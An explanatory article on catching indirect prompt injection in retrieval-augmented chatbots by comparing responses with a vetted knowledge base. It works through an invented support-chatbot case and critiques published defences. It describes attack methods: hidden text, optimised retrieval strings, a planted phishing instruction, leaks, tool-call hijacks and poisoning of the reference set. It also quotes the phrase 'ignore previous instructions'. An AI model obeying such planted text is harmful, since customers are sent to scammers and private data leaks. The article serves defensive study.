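# Checking a Model's Responses Against a Trusted Knowledge Base to Detect Indirect Prompt Injection

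## How retrieved documents can hijack a response, and what the check compares

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages from a document store and places them in a language model's prompt, and the model answers from them. Companies use RAG for support chatbots and internal search because it supplies information that the model's training did not include, such as a current price list or last month's change to the leave policy. However, other people write these passages, and if one contains an instruction, the model may follow it. In an attack that security researchers call indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants an instruction in content that the system will later retrieve, rather than typing it into the chatbot.

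One defence checks the finished response rather than the retrieved documents. Before the user sees the response, a program, here called a response similarity check, compares it with passages that the operator trusts. If the two are too dissimilar, the program blocks the response or sends it for review. No published experiment appears to have tested exactly this arrangement against indirect injection, so most of the evidence about how well it works comes from related checks and from studies of similarity scores.

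### From document to answer

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, give "How do I submit my travel reimbursement?" as an example of an ordinary question to such a system. Five things happen around it:

1. Long before anyone asks, the software splits each document into short passages. Embedding models, which do the next step, accept only so much text. One that Chang and colleagues mention stops at 512 tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one.
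2. An embedding model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Its makers train it so that related texts get nearby lists.
3. When the question arrives, the same model embeds it, and the software retrieves the passages whose embeddings lie closest. Chang and colleagues use the top five in their experiments.
4. The software assembles a prompt out of the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the retrieved passages and the employee's question.
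5. The model generates a response.

Step 3 needs a measure of closeness, and the usual one is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries. The bottom is the product of their lengths, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result ranges from −1 to 1, and 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction.

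Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two invented ones are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the company's reimbursement policy has the embedding (4, 3) and a chatbot's answer about reimbursements has (3, 4). The products add up to 12 + 12 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Now suppose an injected instruction has turned the answer into an advertisement for a trading app, with the embedding (−5, 12). The products add up to −20 + 36 = 16, the lengths are 5 and 13, and the similarity is 16/65, or about 0.25. Doubling (3, 4) to (6, 8) would leave the first score at 0.96, because the similarity doesn't depend on length. Some systems use cosine distance instead, which is 1 minus the similarity, or 0.04 and about 0.75 for these two answers.

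The response similarity check runs after step 5 and uses this same measure from step 3, with the finished response in place of the question.

### Where an outsider's text gets in

The retrieval corpus is everything the system can fetch from, and outsiders can often write to it without breaking into anything. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who has no access to the model and uses only legitimate channels, such as a product review, a support ticket, or a web page that the system indexes. One poisoned document can then affect every user whose question retrieves it.

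The text therefore enters before step 1, and the software splits and embeds it like any other text. Crude attacks tend to fail at retrieval. Chang and colleagues planted malicious text in 11 standard search collections and found that natural questions never retrieved it, because legitimate documents were always a closer match. But when they put a short, optimised string of tokens in front of the malicious text, it was retrieved nearly every time across eight embedding models, so operators can't assume that irrelevant malicious text will stay out of the prompt.

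Human readers may not notice the injected text either. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, from April 2026, describes attackers shrinking text to a single pixel, fading its colour until it is barely visible, or placing it in page comments and metadata that a browser doesn't display.

Once the passage reaches step 4, it sits in the same stream of tokens as the operator's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this is so hard to fix by comparing it with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command on the site's database. Parameterised queries fix SQL injection by guaranteeing that the database engine will never interpret the user's input as a command. This works because databases handle commands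 and data differently, but a language model predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it, and nothing inside it enforces a distinction between the operator's instructions and a document's contents.

David C gives the example of a recruitment tool whose operator instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. David C considers it useful to train a model to prioritize the operator's instructions, or to mark retrieved passages as data. But these methods add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology doesn't have, and he thinks it possible that nobody will ever fully fix the vulnerability. He advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, and distrusting any product that claims to stop them.

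### How common injections are

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and a fourth co-author (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses in the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases that suggest an injection, such as "ignore previous instructions". They then reviewed the matches, partly by hand, to remove tutorials and news stories about prompt injection. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections, found on 9,676 pages. This rate of about eight pages per million is a lower bound, since a phrase search misses injections in other languages or unfamiliar wording.

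Site operators had written about four-fifths of these injections, often to annoy or repel the crawlers that collect their pages. Third parties, such as job advertisers and forum commenters, had placed the remaining 2,344 on somebody else's platform, and these are probably more relevant to a company with a chatbot. After adding results from two other search services, the team had 15,387 injections, of which only 13 tried to extract data.

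Most attempts also fail. The team gave 100 of the injections to 13 models, along with a request to summarise the page. The models obeyed the injection in 3.9% of runs when the page was stripped to plain text, and in 1.1% when it kept its HTML markup. The higher figure is likely more relevant to RAG systems, because a model can tell from markup that text was hidden, and these systems commonly discard markup before they split a document.

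Google scanned several editions of Common Crawl and found a 32% relative increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, though it described the attempts as unsophisticated. These scans don't measure injections in private corpora, and an attacker targeting a particular company would presumably take more care than most people who plant injections on public web pages.

### What the check compares

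The check assumes that a response that obeyed an injected instruction should contain material that the operator's trusted passages do not. Ahmed and colleagues define three goals for an attacker, each of which leaves a trace in the response. If the attacker overrides the operator's instructions, the response departs measurably from the persona or policy that the operator set. If the attacker steals data, the response contains fragments of the system prompt or of private content. If the attacker gets the system to produce output it would normally block, such as misinformation, the response trips a content-moderation rule.

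A check of this kind doesn't have to recognise the attack. This matters because, as David C points out, there are endless ways to rephrase "ignore previous instructions", and a filter that looks for known phrases will miss most of them. More generally, the UK government guidance *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, tells departments to examine and sanitise responses from generative AI before returning them.

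Other filters inspect documents before the model reads them. In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) built a filter that scores each web page for relevance and for signs of an embedded instruction, then quarantines suspicious pages. A response similarity check acts after the model has read the injection, so it can hold back a bad answer but can't prevent the hijack.

Whether the check works depends on what it compares the response with. The passages retrieved for the question are already at hand, but they are an unreliable reference because an attacker may have written one of them. If a planted document contains an instruction to send employees to a fake claims portal and the model follows it, the response will closely match that document, and a comparison with the retrieved passages would count the match in the response's favour.

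So the check needs a separate, trusted reference set of passages that the operator has vetted and outsiders cannot edit. The term "knowledge base" can mean either this set or the retrieval corpus. Ahmed and colleagues use it for a store fed by reviews and support tickets, which is a retrieval corpus. The two collections may overlap. For example, a company's chatbot could retrieve from both official policies and a staff forum, while the reference set contains only the policies. The collections differ in who can write to them. An attacker who gets into the reference set can make the check approve a hijacked response, but researchers have mostly neglected how to keep it clean. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted 64 papers mainly about attacks, 42 of which cover attacks that plant content before retrieval. Of the 56 papers mainly about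 defences, only 4 cover defences at that stage, which protect the integrity of the stored knowledge or track where it came from.

Even with a clean reference set, the check can err in both directions. A correct answer drawn from the staff forum may have no counterpart in the official policies, so it will score low. The advertisement for a trading app was an easy case, but a hijacked answer can also stay on the subject. A response that repeats the reimbursement policy accurately and changes only the address for receipts would share nearly all of its content with the trusted text.

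### Counting the mistakes

The check compares a response's score with a threshold to decide whether to pass the response, block it, or send it for review. Three rates measure how well the check performs. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate responses that it flags. The detection rate is the share of hijacked responses that it flags. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal despite the defence.

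The detection rate and the attack success rate are easy to confuse, because an attack can fail without being detected. Suppose a tester makes 200 attack attempts, the model follows the injected instructions in 50 of them, and the check flags and blocks 45 of those 50 responses. The detection rate is 90%. Five attacks got through, so the attack success rate is 5/200, or 2.5%, compared with 25% when the check is off. A different model that follows the injected instructions in only 4 of the 200 attempts has an attack success rate of 2% with no check at all, which is lower than the defended system's.

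An attack success rate is weak evidence of how well a defence works unless the tester also reports the rate without the defence. In a follow-up test of 104 cases, Zhou and colleagues' filter removed text from the model's context, but they could not confirm that the undefended model had followed an injected instruction in any of the cases. They say the test can't estimate how much the filter reduces attack success.

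Even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections, because hijacked responses are likely to be a tiny fraction of the traffic. If a chatbot gives 100,000 responses a day and 10 are hijacked, a check with a 90% detection rate and a 4% false positive rate would flag 9 hijacked responses and about 4,000 legitimate ones. Only about 1 in 445 flagged responses would be hijacked.

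## A worked example: a support chatbot retrieves a poisoned help article

This example and its scores are invented. An online lamp shop runs a support chatbot. The retrieval corpus holds the shop's own help articles and a community page where customers post tips. The trusted reference set holds only the shop's articles, which staff have vetted. A scammer posts a community article called "How to get your refund faster". Most of it repeats the shop's real policy, which helps it match customers' questions. It also contains white text on a white background instructing the chatbot to end every answer about refunds by asking the customer to confirm a card number at lamp-refunds.example.

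A customer asks how to return a lamp. The software retrieves the scammer's article along with some of the shop's, the model follows the hidden instruction, and the response reads:

1. You can return a lamp within 30 days of delivery.
2. It must be unused and in its original box.
3. Print the prepaid label from your order page.
4. We refund your card within five working days of receiving the parcel.
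5. To release your refund, confirm your card number at lamp-refunds.example.

The first four sentences are correct, and the fifth sends the customer to the scammer.

### Scoring the response sentence by sentence

Before the customer sees the response, the check does the following:

1. It splits the response into sentences.
2. It embeds each sentence with the model that embedded the trusted passages.
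3. For each sentence, it computes the cosine similarity to every trusted passage and keeps the highest.
4. It takes the lowest of these sentence scores as the score of the response.
5. If that score is below the threshold, it blocks the response or sends it for review.

As a formula:

score(r) = min over j of [ max over p in T of cos(φ(r_j), φ(p)) ]

Here r_j is the j-th sentence of the response r, T is the trusted reference set, p is a passage in T, and φ turns a text into its embedding. Each sentence's score is its highest similarity to any passage in T, because a sentence needs only one passage to support it. The formula then takes the lowest of these scores, because one bad sentence is enough to harm the customer.

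Suppose the shop has three relevant passages and a threshold of 0.60:

| Sentence | Returns policy | Postage labels | Refund times | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Within 30 days | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| 2. Unused, in its box | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| 3. Print the label | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| 4. Five working days | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 5. Confirm your card | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

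The lowest score in the last column is 0.46, so the check blocks the response. It can also show a reviewer which sentence caused the block.

Published methods use both halves of this formula, though not in quite this combination. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) looks for errors in news summaries by finding the article sentence that best supports each summary sentence, then averaging the results. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) uses two relevant scores to look for errors in RAG responses. The first is the highest cosine similarity between the embedding of the whole response and that of any retrieved document. The second is the lowest score of any sentence in the response, as above, but with entailment in place of cosine similarity. One text entails another if the truth of the first makes the second true, and a trained classifier can estimate the probability of this. Both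 scores compare the response with the retrieved documents, while the lamp shop's check uses a separate vetted set.

Cosine similarity takes much less computation than entailment. The shop embeds its trusted passages once, in advance, so checking a five-sentence response requires only five new embeddings and some multiplication. An entailment classifier has to run on every pair of sentence and passage, or 10,000 times for five sentences and 2,000 passages. On one graphics card, Laban and colleagues' sentence-pair method processed about 435 articles a minute, compared with 6,200 for a similar classifier that read each article and summary whole. A shop that wanted entailment could use cosine similarity to find the few closest passages and run the classifier only on those.

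### Why scoring the whole response is weaker

Averaging the five sentence scores would give 0.77, and the response would pass comfortably. Laban and colleagues give a similar example, a three-sentence summary whose sentences score 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04 for entailment, for an average of 0.67. The article doesn't support the last sentence at all, yet when they gave the classifier the whole article and the whole summary at once, it put the probability of entailment at 0.91.

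Embedding the whole response at once has the same problem, and a simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each embedding contains just two numbers, the four legitimate sentences and the trusted passage all have the embedding (1, 0), and the injected sentence has (0, 1), at right angles to them. If the embedding of the whole response is the average of its sentences, it is (0.8, 0.2), and its similarity to the trusted passage is

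0.8 / √(0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.97

The injected sentence scores 0 on its own. The whole response would score 0.99 if it had nine legitimate sentences instead of four, so an attacker can hide the injected sentence better by letting the model write a long, mostly correct answer around it.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, proved a general version of this result. For k sentence embeddings of length 1,

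C_mean = 1 − √(1 − ((k − 1)/k) × C_pair)

where C_pair is the average cosine distance between pairs of sentences and C_mean is the average distance between the averaged embedding and the sentences that went into it. The more the sentences differ, the worse the average represents them. In the simplified example, four of the ten pairs are at distance 1 and the other six at distance 0, so C_pair is 0.4 and C_mean is about 0.18. But the loss falls almost entirely on the odd one out. Each legitimate sentence is only 0.03 away from the average, and the injected sentence is 0.76 away.

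Real embedding models seem to behave roughly as if they average the sentences in a text, although they process the whole text together and each word's contribution depends on the words around it. When Gao and colleagues embedded groups of ten sentences from scientific papers as single texts, the two quantities in the formula still rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) found in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* that a weighted sum of sentence embeddings could account for about 88% of the variance in a whole text's embedding. That figure is somewhat generous because they fitted the weights separately to each text.

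Lee and colleagues also inserted irrelevant placeholder text into documents and measured how much the embeddings changed. When the insertion made up 20% of the content, the same proportion as one sentence in five, and came at the end, the document's average similarity to the original was 0.963 to 0.999, depending on the type of model. When it came at the beginning, the range was 0.819 to 0.981. The 0.97 in the simplified example falls within both ranges, but these figures don't measure how well a check would catch a phishing sentence, because each document was compared with its own unaltered version.

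Many embedding models give more weight to the start of a text. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports that on one dataset, using OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the embedding of a full text had a similarity of 0.87 to the embedding of its beginning and 0.73 to the embedding of its end. The scammer's instruction puts the link in the last sentence of the response, where a whole-response score would probably be least sensitive to it.

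The simplified example is also unrealistic because unrelated sentences rarely score 0. Gao and colleagues measured the average cosine distance between sentences from the same collection and got about 0.8 with one popular model, 0.6 with another and 0.2 with a third. A distance of 0.2 is a similarity of 0.8, so with the third model the lamp shop's threshold of 0.60 would let nearly everything through. The shop has to calibrate its threshold for the model it uses.

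Splitting texts into sentences helps some models more than others. Laban and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of good summaries and the share of bad summaries that a method classifies correctly. Guessing scores 50%. One entailment classifier rose from 56.4% on whole texts to 70.3% on sentence pairs. Another, trained on additional data, scored 72.1% both ways. The study did not test cosine similarity, so the gain from splitting with that method could be larger or smaller.

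An attacker can also dilute a malicious instruction within a single sentence by combining it with a trusted one. The model could write "Print the prepaid label from your order page, then confirm your card number at lamp-refunds.example." If one half of that sentence points in the trusted direction and the other at right angles to it, their average scores 0.71 and passes. One remedy is to break sentences into simpler statements before scoring, as *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (2024) does for summaries, though the extra step can introduce errors.

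### Four attack outcomes

The phishing link is only one thing a scammer might want. Suppose the hidden instruction had asked for something else, and the rest of the response stayed the same:

| Attack outcome | What changes | Lowest score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | The response adds "To release your refund, confirm your card number at lamp-refunds.example." | 0.46 | Block |
| False fact | "Within 30 days" becomes "within 14 days" | 0.81 | Pass |
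| Leak | The response adds "Staff may offer 15% off to customers who threaten to cancel." | 0.81 | Pass |
| Tool call | The text doesn't change, but the model emails the customer's order history to the scammer | 0.81 | Pass |

The phishing sentence should score low because the shop's articles contain no request to confirm a card number on another website. It does share the words "refund" and "card" with the shop's passages, so it would probably score higher than an advertisement for a trading app. A scammer can therefore raise the score by copying more of the shop's wording, as in the earlier example of a changed address for receipts.

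The false fact passes because "within 14 days of delivery" and "within 30 days of delivery" differ by only one number, and an embedding mostly reflects the subject and wording they share. A sentence with the opposite meaning, such as one saying that the shop does not accept returns, could also score high.

*Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a system that combines several signals to detect poisoned documents. Each run of 100 samples included about 15 poisoned ones. The system caught all the samples with an appended instruction to override the operator, and none with names or numbers swapped in place. With so few samples, the true detection rate for swaps could be as high as 20%. The test measured whether the system detected poisoned documents, not whether the model repeated the false information. The perfect score on instructions is weak evidence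 for how well a response check would work, because it relied heavily on rules that recognise override phrases, and a hijacked response doesn't have to contain any.

An entailment check should in principle catch the false fact, because a 30-day policy doesn't entail a 14-day one. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, the documentation for a commercial service that scores responses against reference texts, gives the example of a sentence that names Google's founders correctly but gets the founding year wrong, which the service treats as entirely ungrounded. However, Sinha's entailment score did no better than cosine similarity on plausible errors written by ChatGPT. Giri and colleagues used the same classifier and found that it gave a contradiction score of about 0.99 both to real contradictions and to unrelated text, so it could not reliably tell a changed refund period from a sentence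 on another subject.

A larger language model might do better as a judge. *MIRAGE* (2025), a study of poisoning attacks, measures whether an attack has worked by giving a judge model the question, the answer and a trusted source document. The judge decides whether the document supports every statement in the answer, and whether the answer contradicts the document or adds new information. The lamp shop wants a similar check, but *MIRAGE* uses it to measure attacks, not stop them, and the shop would have to pay for an extra model call for every response. The judge's instructions also count an answer as misled if it contains information missing from the document, even if that information is true.

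The leak passes the check because the shop included its staff handbook in the reference set. The leaked sentence closely matches a trusted passage and scores about 0.97, so sentence 2 still has the lowest score, at 0.81. Staff confirmed that the handbook was accurate, but that doesn't mean customers should read it. If the shop removed internal documents from the reference set, this sentence might score low. But a leaked system prompt that describes the refund policy could still resemble the public articles. To catch leaks, the shop needs to compare responses with a list of private texts that they should not resemble.

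The tool call passes because the check scores only the text of the reply. Some chatbots can send emails, look up orders or issue refunds through tools, and an injected instruction can trigger one of these actions while leaving the reply unchanged. Even a low score might come too late, because the model often calls the tool before it writes its reply. To prevent this, the shop would have to check each call before it runs, for example by allowing emails only to the address on the customer's account.

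### The same attack with a poisoned reference set

Now suppose an employee copies popular community articles into the reference set and doesn't notice the white text. The phishing response is unchanged, but sentence 5 now has a fourth passage to match:

| Sentence | Highest score before | Highest score after |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Within 30 days | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 2. Unused, in its box | 0.81 | 0.83 |
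| 3. Print the label | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 4. Five working days | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 5. Confirm your card | 0.46 | 0.93 |

The lowest score rises from 0.46 to 0.83, and the response passes. The phishing sentence now scores highest in the response because the model copied it almost word for word from the scammer's article.

This happens because step 3 of the algorithm keeps the highest similarity for each sentence, so adding a passage can raise a score but never lower it. One poisoned passage is therefore enough to get an injected sentence past the check, however many clean passages surround it. For the same reason, a shop that keeps adding legitimate passages to reduce false alarms will probably also miss more attacks.

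Comparing an answer with the retrieved passages has the same weakness. Giri and colleagues' entailment score, used alone, caught none of the poisoned samples in a test that mixed several kinds of poisoning. The score compared each answer with the retrieved documents, which could include the poisoned ones. They intended it to measure factual support and left poison detection to other components.

### Other things to compare the response with

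Trusted passages are the most direct reference, and checking against them takes little computing. Most of the effort is staff time, because staff have to vet the passages and update them whenever a policy changes. If the shop extends its return period to 60 days and forgets to update the reference set, the check probably won't detect the mismatch, for the same reason that it missed the false fact. If the shop launches a new service before adding an article about it, the check may block correct answers about that service.

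Another option is to have the model write a second answer using only trusted passages, and compare the two answers. The second answer would usually have a similar greeting and style, so differences in wording would cause fewer false alarms. However, every question needs another retrieval and another generation, which roughly doubles the cost of running the model. The method also fails when the trusted passages don't cover the question, because the second answer will be a refusal or a guess, and a correct first answer will look suspicious by comparison.

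It's also unclear why the shop wouldn't just send the customer the second answer. The first answer is worth having only if it contains something useful from the community page, but then the two answers should differ. The shop would need another check to tell whether a difference is useful or harmful.

If the shop uses a second answer, it must keep the scammer's article out of the second prompt. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies answer from the same retrieved passages and checked whether they agreed. When poisoned passages dominated, agreement reached 0.96 while the attack succeeded nearly 99% of the time. They argue that using different models doesn't make the answers independent if all the models read the same text. They favour the approach of RobustRAG, an earlier defence that generates an answer from each passage separately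 and then combines the answers. Their attacks planted false facts rather than instructions. No published study appears to have tested a second answer generated only from trusted passages as a defence against indirect injection.

The option that takes the least compute is to store one good reply and compare every response with it. Ahmed and colleagues use this check in their defence for a customer-support chatbot. At deployment, the program saves a sample reply that fits the chatbot's persona. It then measures the cosine distance between that reply and each new response, and escalates responses with a distance above 0.40. The team chose this threshold using 200 pairs of benign responses, and the comparison added a median of 17.9 milliseconds.

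A stored reply needs little upkeep but contains almost no information about whether an answer is correct. If the lamp shop stored a reply about returns, a correct answer about bulb sizes could be further from it than the phishing response, which is mostly about returns. Ahmed and colleagues' comparison also covers the whole response, so a malicious sentence can go undetected among four ordinary ones. Of the 32 attacks that got past their full defence, 7 produced responses that were too close to the persona to exceed the threshold. They treat a large distance as a reason for human review and don't block automatically, which seems sensible given how much legitimate answers vary.

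### Legitimate sentences that score low

The sentence-level algorithm can also flag legitimate responses, because a single low-scoring sentence makes the whole response fail. If each legitimate sentence independently had a 2% chance of scoring below the threshold, the check would wrongly flag about 10% of five-sentence responses and 18% of ten-sentence ones. Laban and colleagues warn that each sentence's highest score is sensitive to noise, and they got better results from a version that learned from all the scores for each sentence (74.4% balanced accuracy, compared with 72.1%). The lamp shop uses the lowest of these highest scores, which is probably even more sensitive to noise.

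Some ordinary sentences have no counterpart in a help article at all:

| Type | Example | Possible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | "Thanks for getting in touch!" | Exempt wording that the shop has approved |
| Refusal | "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." | Use a fixed refusal and exempt it |
| Arithmetic | "Your parcel came on 3 March, so you have until 2 April." | Recalculate the date in ordinary code |
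| General knowledge | "An E27 bulb has a screw base 27 mm wide." | Add a passage, or send it for review |

The arithmetic example is correct under a 30-day policy, but no article contains those dates. A program can look up the delivery date, add 30 days and confirm the result, which is more reliable than any similarity score. General knowledge is harder to check because the shop can't write down every true fact about lamps, so it may have to choose between reviewing sentences that rely on general knowledge and telling the model to avoid them.

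Sentences that combine several passages can also score low. The 2024 study of summaries found that 18–48% of summary sentences, depending on the dataset, merged more than one source sentence, and in at least half of these cases the source sentences weren't close together. A chatbot might write "Return it unused within 30 days and we'll refund you five working days after it arrives", which draws on two of the shop's passages and may not closely match either. Giri and colleagues also found that openings such as "Based on the provided context" lowered the entailment scores of correct answers. The shop could tell its model to leave out such openings, or remove them before scoring.

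Google Cloud's service decides for each sentence whether a grounding check is necessary, and its documentation gives "Here is what I found." as an example that needs none. The lamp shop could similarly use a classifier to skip sentences that contain no factual claim. But the classifier might reasonably skip "Please confirm your card number at lamp-refunds.example" too, because it is a request. It would be safer to exempt only complete sentences from an approved list, and never a sentence that contains a link, a phone number, or a request for payment details. Otherwise the scammer could disguise the attack as a greeting by writing "Thanks for getting in touch, just confirm your card at lamp-refunds.example" for the model to repeat.

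## Two chatbot defences that inspect the response last

The lamp shop and its scores are imaginary. The closest published measurements for chatbots come from two layered defences that inspect the finished response as their last step. Ahmed and colleagues, who use the stored-reply check mentioned earlier, published one in June 2026. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Ramakrishnan and Balaji, 2025) describes the other. Neither defence compares the response with a trusted knowledge base, so their results are evidence about output checks in general, not about the lamp shop's check.

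### Six tests on one response

Ahmed and colleagues built a customer-support chatbot that answers from 500 documents taken from public product documentation and FAQ pages. The chatbot puts the three closest passages in the prompt. Its system prompt gives it a support persona and forbids it to reveal the prompt, adopt another role or discuss anything other than customer support. They ran the chatbot on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

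Their defence has three layers. Input screening looks for known attack phrases in the user's question and runs a small classifier on it. Context labelling tags every part of the prompt as coming from the operator, the retrieved documents or the user, and tells the model to refuse orders that conflict with the operator's. It also scans the retrieved passages for override phrases. Output auditing then applies six tests to the response:

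| Test | When it fires | Action |
|---|---|---|
| System-prompt match | Cosine similarity to the system prompt is 0.85 or more | Block |
| Role words | The response contains a word such as "JAILBREAK" | Block |
| Acknowledgement | The response acknowledges an injected instruction | Block |
| Harmful content | Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, gives a score of 0.5 or more | Block |
| Earlier suspicion | Input screening flagged the question | Human review |
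| Persona drift | Cosine distance from the stored reply is above 0.40 | Escalate |

Two of these tests use embeddings. The system-prompt match blocks a response that is too similar to a private text, and the lamp shop would need this kind of test to catch its leak. The drift check is more like the lamp shop's own check because it escalates a response that is too different from an approved one, but its reference is a single reply in the right persona rather than a knowledge base. The team's cut-off of 0.40 also appears in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), which reports it for a production system that checks whether a rewritten instruction is still the same instruction.

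### What output auditing contributed

The team tested every combination of layers on 284 attacks and 224 benign questions, and averaged the results over the three models:

| Layers switched on | Attack success rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0.0% |
| Input screening | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Context labelling | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| Output auditing | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| Screening and labelling | 31.5% | 5.8% |
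| Screening and auditing | 26.7% | 6.9% |
| Labelling and auditing | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| All three | 11.3% | 4.8% |

Output auditing cut the attack success rate from 71.4% to 38.6%, more than any other single layer. It acts only after the model has answered, and the team set the models to give nearly repeatable answers, so roughly the same attacks should have hijacked the model with and without it. On that assumption, it detected about 46% of hijacked responses. Ahmed and colleagues report a detection rate of 61.4%, but they define this as 100% minus the attack success rate, which includes attacks that would have failed anyway. By their definition, the chatbot with no defence has a detection rate of 28.6%.

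When the other two layers were already on, adding output auditing cut the attack success rate from 31.5% to 11.3%, or by 64%. All three layers together reduced the rate by 60.1 percentage points, which is less than the 79.6 points their individual reductions add up to. In percentage points, then, the combined effect does not exceed the sum of the individual contributions, as claimed in the abstract. A weaker version of the claim holds, because if each layer let through the same proportion of attacks regardless of what else was on, about 17% would succeed against all three, rather than the measured 11.3%.

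These results don't show how much the drift check contributes. The team switched whole layers on and off rather than individual tests, so Llama Guard 2 and the system-prompt match could account for most of the 46%. The results also depend on the mix of attacks. Of the 284 in the test set, 184 were direct ones that a user would type, and only 100 arrived through documents.

The attacks that beat the full defence provide a little more detail. The team reviewed 32 of them:

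| Reason given | Attacks |
|---|---|
| New phrasing got past input screening | 12 |
| An implicit instruction got past the document scan | 8 |
| Persona drift stayed below the threshold | 7 |
| The attack built up over several turns | 5 |

The drift check must have missed all 32 attacks, because under the team's algorithm a response that scores above the drift threshold never goes straight to the user. The reviewers blamed the drift check for only 7 of them.

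The table also includes five attacks that built up over several turns, although Ahmed and colleagues say they tested every attack as a single, independent question. It lists 32 successful attacks, which is 11.3% of 284, but testing three models meant 852 attempts, so about 96 should have succeeded at that rate. They don't say which model the 32 came from, or whether it is an average.

### When the filter also keeps the score

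Ahmed and colleagues count a data theft as successful if the response has a cosine similarity of 0.85 or more to the system prompt. Output auditing blocks responses at the same threshold. They don't say which embedding model they use for scoring, but if it is the one output auditing uses, auditing brings the success rate for data theft to zero by definition. They report that their defence works best against data theft, and credit the similarity test. Leaks that scored 0.84 would not have changed this result, because they would not have been counted as successful.

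A harmful leak could also score much lower than that, because the test scores the response as a whole. If the chatbot added a staff discount code from the system prompt to an ordinary answer about refunds, the filter would probably let the response through, and the scorer would record a failed attack.

Llama Guard 2 likewise both blocks harmful responses and counts them. Yet the team reports that harmful output remained harder to suppress than data theft, which is hard to explain unless the filter and the scorer used different settings. The team uses a separate judge, GPT-4o, only for attacks that override the operator's instructions, to check whether the response has left the persona.

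A human annotator checked 100 of the scorers' decisions and mostly agreed with them. For data theft, Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.94. So the 0.85 rule may be a fair definition for the leaks in this dataset, which perhaps repeated the system prompt at length, but it is poorly suited to comparing the defence with and without the filter, because the filter applies the same rule.

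In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner ablation (a test that removes one component at a time), but it has a similar flaw. They put three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt and attacked it with a program that revised its prompts based on the chatbot's replies. Their output filter blocks any response that contains text from the system prompt. With all defences on, none of 5,000 attacks produced a leak, and with only the output filter removed, 23 did. But their scorer finds leaks by searching the response for the secrets, the persona's name, and runs of seven or more words from the system prompt. These all come from the system prompt, so the filter blocks what the scorer counts. If the model spelled a secret backwards, the filter would let it through and the scorer would miss it.

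The 23 leaks were also minor. A response's score rises by 0.30 for each secret it contains, and the highest score among the 23 was 0.10, so none contained a secret. The filter looks more useful as the only defence. It went 500 rounds of ten attacks without a recorded leak, while each of the other single defences reached a score of 0.9, roughly equivalent to leaking all three secrets, in under 300 rounds. These attacks were typed into the chat, not placed in retrieved documents. Most of the team works for Swept AI, which offers tools for verifying such defences.

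### Numbers that don't fit together

Several of Ahmed and colleagues' other figures conflict. They list 612 attacks from public benchmarks, 188 that an expert wrote by hand, and 1,440 paraphrases, which add up to 2,240. Their summary of the dataset gives 2,840, and they don't explain the other 600. They also say they collected as many benign questions as attacks, and they count 2,240 benign questions, so the larger total may be the mistake.

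A more serious problem is that the false positive rates are inconsistent. The full defence wrongly stops 4.8% of benign questions, while input screening alone stops 5.1%. The team counts a false positive whenever any layer blocks or sanitises a benign question. Input screening runs first and sees only the user's text, so it should stop the same questions whatever comes after it. Adding layers therefore cannot lower the rate, and the full defence's rate should be at least 5.1%.

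Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to context labelling, which they say lets fewer injections reach output auditing, so that auditing makes fewer mistakes on borderline benign questions. But the false positive rate counts only benign questions, which contain no injections to remove. Labelling could still change the model's answers to benign questions so that output auditing blocks fewer of them, but in their results, adding labelling to output auditing raised the rate from 6.7% to 7.4%. Labelling also can't unblock a question that input screening has already blocked.

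The gap is tiny, about 2 answers out of 672 (224 questions on three models), but it isn't sampling noise, because the same questions should go through the same screening each time. The 5.1% is also odd, since 11 questions out of 224 would be 4.9% and 12 would be 5.4%. An average over three models could give 5.1%, but input screening doesn't involve the model, so it should stop the same number of questions for all three. Perhaps the team changed some thresholds between configurations, or used different questions for some of them. Either way, the rows of the table aren't strictly comparable.

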